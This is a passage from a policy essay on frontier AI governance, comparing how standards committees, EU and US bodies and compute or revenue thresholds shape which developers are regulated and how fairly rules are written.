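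A campaign group on such a committee can therefore block a draft as easily as a large company can. The agency may also pay the costs of members who could not otherwise afford to take part. The 1,000 participants in Brussels, by contrast, could only advise the chairs.

Supporters of the American procedure expected it to save time and prevent lawsuits. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), mainly on rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. The negotiated rules took about three years on average, nearly as long as the agency's other rules. Opponents challenged six of the 12 finished rules in court, a higher rate than for the agency's significant rules in general. Coglianese suggested that negotiation can create new disputes, such as over who gets to take part and whether the agency has kept to the agreement.

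Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped to develop the procedure, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese's averages included delays unrelated to negotiation, and that his count of lawsuits gave minor challenges that were soon settled the same weight as serious ones. Coglianese rejected these criticisms. Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein made a different case for negotiation in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000). Using interviews with participants in the agency's rule-makings, they found that people who had negotiated a rule were more satisfied with the process and the result than people who had taken part in the ordinary way.

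The sample has only 12 rules, so reclassifying two or three lawsuits would change the results considerably. Agencies also chose which rules to negotiate, and may have picked unusually easy or unusually contentious ones. The evidence gives little reason to expect large savings, though it doesn't show that negotiation makes things worse. The participants' greater satisfaction has some value, but an industry and its usual critics could all be happy with a rule that keeps out a company that wasn't invited to negotiate.

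Giving every participant a veto would probably be a mistake for frontier AI. With one, Meta could have blocked the European code instead of just refusing to sign it, and so could a campaign group that thought any likely text too weak. The EU's method produced a text within ten months of the opening meeting, largely because the chairs could decide without everyone's consent.

### Did independent drafters make up for unequal access?

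The chairs limited what the largest companies could gain. No developer could write or veto a clause, and the final code kept some provisions that the industry had resisted. Under one of these, developers of the most advanced models should use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. That requirement might well have been weaker if the companies had written the code themselves and sent it to the Commission for approval.

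But independence only protects against the drafters' own interests. An impartial chair who gets a detailed account of a test's costs from developers, and an emoji from everyone else, will still know much more about the costs than about the other participants' views. Wagner described a similar problem in American agencies. The chairs also could not control the Commission's need for signatures or who it allowed to see the final draft. They offset some of the inequality, but a fairer schedule and equal access to documents would have reduced it directly.

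The rules themselves treat smaller developers reasonably well. A company whose models do not pose systemic risk can ignore all ten safety and security commitments. It gets a standard documentation form, which should be cheaper than designing one, and some open-source developers are exempt from the transparency duties. Small developers with EU operations could apply to take part in the drafting on the same terms as Google, but their main disadvantage was the workload. Large companies had policy teams, while a start-up might have had to take an engineer off its product to read three drafts in four months.

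Companies that build products on other firms' models had more reason to complain, because they had no separate workshop until after the third draft, although the code affects what a developer must tell them about its model. Civil society organisations also protested that the third draft shifted the job of assessing some risks onto these companies. Hundreds of businesses can use the result of a single test by the developer, so making each business run its own test raises the total cost and puts more of it on small firms, which usually know less about the model.

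A future code could fix much of this without giving up independent drafters. The AI Office could hold workshops for downstream companies and civil society before the second draft, publish edited minutes of every workshop and send the final text to all participants on the same day. The chairs could also publish their reasons for each major change beside the comments that requested it. Outsiders could then judge whether Google and Microsoft had persuaded the chairs to move illegal discrimination to the optional list or the chairs had reached that view on their own.

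## Technical standards bodies

Committees that write technical standards have long had fixed rules about who may join, how members vote and how objections are handled, whereas the EU improvised much of the procedure for its code of practice. The committees' standards are voluntary when published, but governments often write them into law. A company that controls such a committee may therefore be able to shut out a competitor without lobbying any officials.

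### How a committee makes a standard

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, accredits other organisations to write standards and approves their work as American National Standards if they have followed its rules.

Suppose an engineer proposes a standard way to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. An organisation accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) announces the project, so that anyone affected can ask to take part, and sets up a committee to write a draft. Committee members vote yes, no with reasons, or abstain, and the public can comment. The committee must consider each objection and tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. If an objection remains unresolved, all the voting members see it and can change their votes. ANSI then checks that the organisation followed the procedure, but it doesn't assess the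 quality of the test.

Anyone the standard would directly and materially affect must be able to take part without unreasonable financial barriers. The committee must balance different interests, such as those of producers, users and independent experts. No person, company or interest may dominate it by having so much leverage that other views don't get a fair hearing, but nobody has to test for dominance unless someone affected complains of it in writing. Anyone affected can also appeal, first to the organisation and then to ANSI.

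Consensus in this system means more than a majority but less than unanimity. Under a common voting rule, most of the committee must vote and at least two-thirds of the votes must be in favour. For safety standards, ANSI's traditional test of balance is that no interest holds more than a third of the seats. On a committee of 30, AI developers could hold ten. If everyone voted, they could neither pass a standard alone nor block one that the other 20 members supported. But if one of those 20 abstained, such as a campaign group too busy to vote, the developers could block the standard, because it would get only 19 of 29 votes, or 65.5%.

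The effect of the balance rule also depends on how the organisation sorts people into interest categories. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, say that balance has no generally accepted definition and that organisations apply it in very different ways. A frontier developer, a cloud company that has invested in it and a consultant who works for both could each count as a separate interest on the same committee.

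Appeals against technical standards are narrow in scope. In August 2026, ASB (2026), a forensic science standards body, answered a complaint that one group dominated its committee on document examination. It said that two appeal panels had already rejected the claim, and that such appeals could not settle the standard's technical content or the objector's antitrust arguments. This is ASB's own account, but the limit it describes is real. A start-up that thought a cyberattack test was badly designed would have to persuade the committee, because an appeal panel would review only how the committee had reached its decision.

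### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

American legislatures and agencies often adopt a standard by naming it in a law or regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Under a 1995 statute, federal agencies must use consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own. When a federal agency incorporates a standard, it adopts one particular edition, so the standards body cannot change the law just by publishing a new one. The FRONTIER Act's reference to "widely-accepted" approaches is looser, because what is widely accepted could change without a vote by an agency.

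The European Commission asks a standards organisation to write a harmonised standard, reviews the result and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal, as it explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. Following the standard brings a presumption of compliance with the law only once it has been cited. In the 2016 James Elliott case, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must monitor how they are made, but says it has no power to interfere in their technical content as long as the standards fit the law.

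### Two cases in the Supreme Court

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers that nearly all American states had adopted by the early 1970s. One part of the code dealt with devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. In 1971 a smaller rival, Hydrolevel, won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer with a device that included a time delay.

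John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. James and the company's president met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay would meet the code. ASME's staff followed their normal routine and passed the letter to Hardin to answer. His reply, on ASME's letterhead, suggested that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

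Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law. ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against ASME, six to three. The Court held that a standards body is liable when people act with the authority it appears to have given them, even if they do so to benefit their own employers. It reasoned that the threat of damages would encourage such bodies to police their volunteers.

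The scheme did not require a majority on any committee. Balance and voting rules applied when ASME changed its code, but Hardin could answer a question about the code by himself. A standards body for AI would receive many such questions, because a phrase like "adequate testing" could mean several things. It would be safer if at least two people with different employers approved each answer and the body published it.

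In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), companies bought the majority they needed to win a vote on a technical standard. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt with little or no change. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and proposed that the code allow it. A specialist panel agreed, but the association's members still had to approve the change at their annual meeting in 1980.

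Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied alone recruited 155, including employees who had nothing to do with electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal to allow plastic conduit failed by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them.

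Allied argued that it was really trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, and that antitrust law protects such attempts. The Supreme Court rejected this by seven votes to two. The association was a private body whose members included companies with an interest in limiting competition, and Allied had helped to make its decision as well as arguing for it. The Court said Allied could have given the association accurate scientific evidence against plastic conduit without risking liability. The ruling made Allied liable only for the harm that the code itself did in the market, not for harm caused by governments adopting it.

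The steel companies took advantage of the meeting's openness, since anyone who paid could join and vote. Limiting how many votes each interest could cast would have stopped them but would also have made the meeting less open.

The two judgments give standards bodies and their members a good reason to act fairly, but they came too slowly to protect a competitor in a fast-moving market. Hydrolevel waited 11 years from the letter to the Supreme Court's ruling, and Indian Head waited eight years from the vote. In 2004 Congress weakened the deterrent for standards bodies, which can now avoid triple damages by registering their activities with the government. That protection does not extend to companies that misuse a committee.

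### Paying for accounting standards

A standards body can also depend too much on its funders. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) has written American accounting standards since 1973. For its first three decades, it relied on sales of its publications and on donations from accounting firms and companies that had to follow its standards.

The danger of funding standards bodies through donations became obvious when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The international accounting board had asked Enron for money, and emails released by a Senate committee showed Enron's auditor asking whether a contribution would give the company any formal or informal access to the standard-setting process.

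The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to pay the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) an annual fee based on their market value, though the smallest are exempt. The money still comes from companies that FASB's standards affect, but none of them can threaten to stop paying. The SEC, the federal financial regulator, recognises FASB's standards and reviews its budget each year.

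The new funding did not stop politicians from trying to influence FASB. In 1993, when it still depended on donations, FASB proposed that companies count employees' stock options as an expense, which would have cut the profits that many technology firms reported. The Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge FASB to drop the proposal, and FASB settled for asking companies to disclose the cost. It tried again in 2004, with the compulsory fee in place. The House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill to block most of the change, but the Senate did not take it up, and the standard went ahead.

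In 2009, though, FASB gave way to pressure from Congress. Banks were reporting huge losses because accounting standards required them to value many assets at current market prices, which had collapsed. At a hearing on 12 March, members of Congress pressed FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to change the standards within weeks and threatened to legislate if he did not. FASB published proposals five days later, took comments for about two weeks and relaxed the standards on 2 April. Some economists also thought the old standards were making the financial crisis worse, so the change may have been reasonable, but FASB would hardly have made it in three weeks without the hearing.

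The comparison between 1993 and 2004 does not isolate the effect of the fee, because Enron and other scandals had also made politicians warier of defending generous accounting. The fee did remove one way for companies to pressure FASB, but they could still lobby Congress, which had given FASB its funding and could take it away.

### Europe's AI standards committee

Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up the main European committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission asked them for standards on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, but not on frontier models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, says the Commission had still not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so their developers have only the code of practice to follow.

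JTC 21 missed its first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. The newsletter adamleonsmith gives two reasons: the committee is one of the largest and most diverse in memory, so agreement takes time, and the Commission wanted standards in areas where there was no established practice to write down.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups could still comment on the drafts, followed by the public and the national standards bodies. If the result of that last consultation was positive, there would be no final vote, and any comments would wait for the next version of the standard. According to the law firm CMS, critics said this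 weakened consensus, and some of the drafters expected it to do serious harm.

Despite these measures, the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 to delay some of its duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites late standards as one reason that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The EU delayed duties for hiring tools and similar systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028.

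As of October 2026, the EU had cited only one AI Act standard, EN 18286, which describes how a company should manage the quality of its AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the citation to 14 October, more than five years after the CEN-CENELEC committee began work. The other standards the Commission requested were still in development.

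A company that does not want these duties gains from every month the committee spends arguing, and it can prolong the delay by raising reasonable objections. I know of no evidence that anyone did this, and the size of the task alone may explain the delays. Still, it is risky to make a law depend on agreement among people who may benefit from failing to agree. The EU could have published its own fallback text early, so that companies had less to gain from waiting.

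The employers of JTC 21's members are hard to identify. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not whom the expert works for. Even the Commission, which has seven officials registered as observers, cannot see this information there. CEN and CENELEC also ask participants, in their code of conduct, not to reveal who said what.

Two counts differ on whether most members come from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that objected to the drafting of the EU's code, tried to identify the members and reported in January 2025 that more than half came from companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts, but it does not say how many people answered. "Independents" could include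 consultants with clients in the industry, so part of the difference may come from classifying the same people differently.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asking that the committee follow rules on members' interests, balanced membership and published minutes like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission replied that experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that such a rule would exclude every company that makes AI systems from the committee. That is a good reason to let companies take part, which they could still do if the experts' employers were made public. The Commission also said that publishing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, since they sell standards.

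The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports Anjinho's decision of 25 November. The Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to push standards bodies to be more transparent, and made several non-binding suggestions for how to do so.

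### What keeps small firms and campaigners out

Time is probably the largest burden of joining a standards committee. JTC 21's full meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 lasted four days, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), and working groups do most of the drafting between such meetings. A start-up with 12 engineers would lose a twelfth of its technical staff if one worked on standards full time. Experts may also have to pay for travel, and some national standards bodies charge for a seat on their committees.

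Reading the standards costs money too. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells EN 18286 from €149.80. That is a small expense compared with an engineer's time, but it adds up for a company that needs several standards, and it is an obstacle for a volunteer or a journalist. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. In 2023 an American appeals court allowed a non-profit to post standards that governments had written into law.

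These rulings help people read the finished law but do less for anyone who wants to change it, because the Commission says that drafts and minutes are not part of the law. People can comment on a draft during public consultation, but by then the committee has made most of its choices. In an article on AI Standards Hub, the creator of a free website that tracks the AI Act standards says that getting a clear picture used to require insider access to meetings or piecing together fragments of minutes.

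The EU pays for some outside groups to take part in setting standards. It gives an average of €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. The total, about €4.2 million a year, has to cover their work on standards of every kind, from toys to machinery.

The funding has clearly secured participation. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, though ECOS mostly observes. EN 18286, the first AI standard with legal force, came from a working group chaired by Small Business Standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) adds that ANEC contributed to the standard from the beginning.

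It is much less clear whether the money has given these four organisations influence. A chair is supposed to be neutral, and the organisations can argue for a change but cannot vote on it, because only national standards bodies can. The Commission's own 2025 evaluation found that they still struggled with long procedures, the cost of taking part, the governance of standards bodies and a lack of skills. Outsiders cannot easily trace their influence, because the working drafts are not public.

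The fast track probably made this worse, because a drafting group made up of already active experts favours organisations that could afford to be active. Publishing drafts and anonymised written objections would cost little and let small firms follow the debate remotely. CEN and CENELEC might lose some sales revenue, which the EU could replace with a grant.

### NIST and its AI centre

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes voluntary guidance that anyone can read free of charge. Its AI Risk Management Framework, released in 2023 after public workshops and several drafts, suggests how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI.

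Such guidance can still gain legal weight. Under Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI. If the FRONTIER Act passed, NIST's work would also be an obvious candidate for a "widely-accepted national" approach.

NIST can also develop consensus standards. *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) lets NIST's information technology laboratory do this under ANSI's rules through a canvass, in which it sends a draft to a list of interested parties for a vote instead of setting up a permanent committee. People don't have to travel to meetings, but whoever draws up the list has a lot of influence.

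NIST works on frontier models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The administration also told CAISI to defend American companies against foreign regulation it considered burdensome. In February 2026 CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which it wants industry to lead. By late 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring frontier developers to follow CAISI's standards or give it their models.

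NIST gets most of its money from Congress, so it does not depend on companies' donations as FASB once did, but it is more exposed to the president. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its risk framework. People can reasonably disagree about whether those subjects belonged there, but NIST had developed the framework through 18 months of public consultation, and politicians ordered the change without new evidence about risk.

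CAISI, which runs the testing agreements, belongs to the department that used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. This arrangement lets officials act quickly on a real danger, but developers might share less if a worrying test result goes to a department that can block their model. Congress could reduce this problem by specifying in law what the centre may pass on to the rest of the department, and when.

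### Can a committee decide how much risk is acceptable?

Under the AI Act, the risk that remains in a high-risk system after its maker has added safeguards must be "acceptable", but the Act does not set a numerical limit. Critics of standards bodies argue that engineers have no special authority to choose one, since the choice depends on how people value safety, fairness and cost.

Measurement can also involve such choices. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 are suitable for the job in group A and 30 in group B. The tool selects 80% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones in each group, so its error rates are the same for both. It picks 52 people from group A, of whom 48 (92%) are suitable, and 31 from group B, of whom 24 (77%) are suitable. An employer who notices this difference might start to distrust group B's candidates. Unless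 the tool is perfect or the groups have the same share of suitable people, nobody can equalize both the error rates and the percentage of selected people who are suitable while keeping the tool useful. A committee that writes one of these measures into a standard therefore takes a side in an argument about fairness.

Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. It is hard to do both when the law uses a word like "acceptable". A committee can define the word, which interprets the law, or let each company define it, which leaves plenty of room for arbitrary choices. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) worry about the second outcome. In *Regulating AI Agents*, they argue that the discretion the AI Act leaves to companies, together with industry's part in writing standards,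 could dilute the Act's limits on AI agents.

The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and refused to accept it for the AI Act's quality management rules because the two use "risk" in fundamentally different senses. ISO's management standards largely address risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could therefore follow the international standard carefully and still neglect harm to outsiders that did not affect its objectives.

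Defenders of standards bodies can reply that committees have always made value judgements. The safety margins in ASME's boiler code, for example, reflect a view about how much extra steel is worth buying to save a life. Hardly anyone objects, because the steel is cheap and people broadly agree on the importance of preventing boiler explosions. There is no such agreement about a hiring tool, or about a model that helps thousands of chemists and might also help a poisoner.

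In aviation, regulators decide how safe an airliner must be, and engineering committees write standards for showing that a design meets the target. The regulators' guidance is that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI regulation cannot use that number, because nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, but it can divide the work in the same way. A public body accountable to voters could decide which capabilities are too dangerous to release without safeguards, and a committee could work out how to test for them. If the committee cannot write a test without making a value judgement, it should list the options and send the question back to the public body.

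Under Article 41 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards it receives are inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use that power, but would reconsider if it judged the finished standards inadequate.

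## Thresholds and tests that decide who is regulated

A technical standard matters only to the companies a law covers, and frontier AI laws use a few numerical thresholds to determine which companies those are. A developer just above a threshold may have to publish a safety framework and pay an outside auditor, while a rival just below it does neither. If their models are equally dangerous, the law treats the two developers unequally from the start, and a fair hearing later will not correct that.

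### What a law can measure

Most frontier AI laws start with the computing power used to train a model, because it is fairly easy to check and a developer knows it in advance. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip from 2023 onwards, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 50,000 chips would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. An inspector who knew how many chips a developer had used, and for how long, could tell roughly whether it had passed the threshold.

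Computing power is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws were relying on the scale of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers were already getting gains elsewhere, for example by letting models reason for longer before they answer. They have also learned to train more efficiently. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ operations, many of them far less. These included models that advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

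That complicates any law with a threshold of 10²⁶. McCandlish was describing single training runs, and the FRONTIER Act also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success), so some of these models may still qualify. The others would not be frontier models under the bill. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if it had ever trained one model above the threshold, but it could release a more capable model below the threshold without the transparency report that the bill requires for frontier models. Obernolte says the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, but a computing threshold no longer reliably identifies the most advanced models.

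Developers can also get around a computing threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains some of the large one's abilities but may take little computing power to train. One proposal, Keep the Future Human, would count the large model's computing toward the small model's total. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 also covered some distilled models. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention distillation.

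Revenue is easier to check than computing power because accountants already audit it, but it is a poor measure of danger. Spending on AI is more closely related to what a company can build, but company accounts have no standard line for it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts money "paid or incurred" for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. A company that uses one data centre both to train models and to serve customers would have to divide the cost, and would have a reason to assign more of it to serving customers. Free computing from an investor might not count. Perversely, a developer that spends more on security and safety testing would also reach the heavier duties sooner.

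A test of capability comes closest to measuring what legislators care about. It is also the hardest to check, because the result depends on how hard the testers try to get the model to perform, and a developer hoping for an exemption would not try very hard. A small company might also have to pay for expensive tests just to learn that the law does not apply to it. Tests also go out of date quickly, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that many benchmarks have become obsolete.

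### The thresholds compared

| Law | Computing power used for the model | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations (systemic risk presumed) | No test |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

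The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer may argue that it does not. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as its test results and number of users. This power makes the EU's law more likely to cover an efficient but dangerous model, but it also gives officials more room to favour one company or pursue another.

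The American thresholds leave officials much less discretion. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft of the federal bill largely shared its definitions with the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The July bill differs from those laws on company size. Its revenue threshold for large developers averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's, but developers must also meet a spending test that California lacks. A software company with $700 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would therefore be a large developer in California but an ordinary frontier developer under the federal bill.

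### Three developers under the FRONTIER Act

Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented companies that have each trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. All three must publish a transparency report before or when they release the model, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Their other obligations depend on the revenue and spending figures in the table.

Alder, a research laboratory, has spent $2 billion on AI over the past 36 months and earned $20 million. It meets the spending test for a large developer but not the revenue test, so a large developer's additional duties do not apply to it. It needs no safety framework, annual audit or registration with the Commerce Department. It also does not have to write the quarterly summaries in which large developers assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. This last exemption may be the biggest gap,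 because a laboratory that sells little may use its best model mainly inside the company. If Alder never released the model, it would not have to produce a transparency report either.

Birch has spent $1.1 billion, little more than half as much as Alder, and earned $60 million. Those figures make it a large developer with all those extra duties.

Cedar has earned $30 billion from a range of businesses and spent $9.8 billion on AI. It is also a large developer. If it spent another $200 million on AI, it would become a very large developer and have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO).

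The bill recalculates these totals on the first day of each month. If Alder signed and was paid for a $31 million contract, and its earlier revenue still counted, it would become a large developer the following month, even though its model would be no more dangerous than before. Once the law had been in force for a year, Alder would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

Congress could drop the revenue test for the large tier without burdening ordinary start-ups, because the spending test already protects companies with little money. Revenue tests are usually justified on the grounds that small companies find fixed compliance costs harder to bear. That is a poor reason to exempt Alder, since a $1 million audit would be 5% of its revenue but only 0.05% of what it has spent on AI. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, is a real company in a similar position.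 It had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 and planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence.

The bill also adds the revenue and spending of a company's affiliates to its own, so that a large company cannot avoid regulation by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But it defines an affiliate as a company connected to another through an intermediary, which literally excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and a court might interpret the definition to include such subsidiaries, but correcting the bill would be easier. An investor that funds most of a start-up's computing without controlling the start-up would not be an affiliate under any reading.

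### A small firm and a very large open model

The lowest tier, ordinary frontier developers, has no minimum size. Future of Privacy Forum reports that the June draft set a revenue threshold for them, but the July bill dropped it. This could matter a great deal to small firms that adapt open models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download.

Suppose a firm of eight people downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it to summarise hospital records, using another 10²¹ operations, or 0.0005% of the original total. The bill defines a frontier model by a total that includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, the original 2 × 10²⁶ operations count towards the total for the firm's version, which would make it a frontier model. Since fine-tuning is a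 kind of training, the firm would have trained a frontier model and would therefore be a frontier developer.

The bill can also be read as excluding the firm. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained such a model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and the firm itself used hardly any. The sponsors' summary does not settle which reading is right, because it states only that the count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification.

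On the harsher reading, the paperwork would be light. Most of the transparency report covers simple facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a firm without a safety framework would have no framework assessments to describe. The daily penalties are more worrying, because a firm that believed the law didn't apply to it would not know it had missed a deadline.

The European Commission addressed the same problem in its 2025 guidelines. As a rough rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The firm in this example would be far below that threshold.

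A good safety argument against exempting every small modification is that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing. A firm of eight people could make a model more dangerous than its original developer left it. A threshold of a third of the original computing is a sensible way to identify who built a model, but it would miss a firm that made the model dangerous this way. Congress could exempt small modifications from the transparency report but keep the duty to report incidents, and add a separate rule for anyone who knowingly removes safeguards.

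### Staying small to avoid a rule

Companies sometimes limit their growth to stay below a threshold. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council and take on other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen examined data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. In one year's data, more than twice as many firms had 49 employees as had 50.

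The economists used the missing firms to estimate what the rules cost, reasoning that if many firms give up profitable growth to avoid a rule, it must be expensive to follow. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These estimates depend heavily on the economists' model. The drop in the number of firms between 49 and 50 employees is much firmer evidence that firms respond to a threshold, though some firms reporting 49 employees may have had more.

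A computing threshold would be easier to avoid than the French one. An employer who stops at 49 employees loses the work of the fiftieth, whereas a developer that stops at 99% of 10²⁶ operations ends up with almost the same model. McCandlish's disclosure is not evidence that Anthropic deliberately stayed below the threshold, since efficient training saves money whatever the law requires. But regulators could look for a cluster of models just below the threshold, as the economists did with French firms.

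AI developers have less reason to hold down their revenue. A company hoping to earn billions is unlikely to stay below $50 million for years to avoid a few million dollars in compliance costs, though it might delay a contract or two. Cedar has a stronger temptation, because it could avoid an IVO by moving a small part of its spending to a partner it did not control.

Legislators could reduce these incentives by adding duties in steps. Alder might need a short framework when its spending reached $1 billion and a full audit at $2 billion, so that no single contract or training run changed its obligations much. But more steps would make the law harder to follow and leave more companies near a threshold.

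### Who can move the line

The bill lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, which fits poorly with its instructions for setting them. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Such advances are usually a reason to lower a threshold, but an Under Secretary who concluded that dangerous models now needed only 3 × 10²⁵ operations could publish that finding and not act on it. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for staying flexible instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, but that praise fits the IVO system better than the thresholds.

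The one-way power protects small companies from officials, because no Under Secretary could lower the revenue test to cover a start-up that had annoyed the White House. But an Under Secretary could still favour a large company. Raising the very large tier's spending threshold from $10 billion to $12 billion, for example, would spare Cedar an IVO for as long as its three-year spending stayed below $12 billion. The change would apply to every company of Cedar's size, and the Under Secretary would have to take public comments on it, so the favour would at least be visible.

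Other laws divide this power differently. A 2025 Senate bill with the same threshold of 10²⁶ would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition but required Congress to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Requiring congressional approval guards against both favours and punishment, but it would be slow. The European Commission can move the EU's threshold in either direction, subject to objection by the European Parliament or member states. For the FRONTIER Act, Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold through notice and comment, but not below a fixed minimum such as 10²⁵. The bill already delays any change by at least 180 days, which would give newly covered companies some time to prepare.

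### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested perplexity as a measure that might track progress better than computing power. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

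In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so developers should compare their progress on that task. Pachocki proposed that they agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

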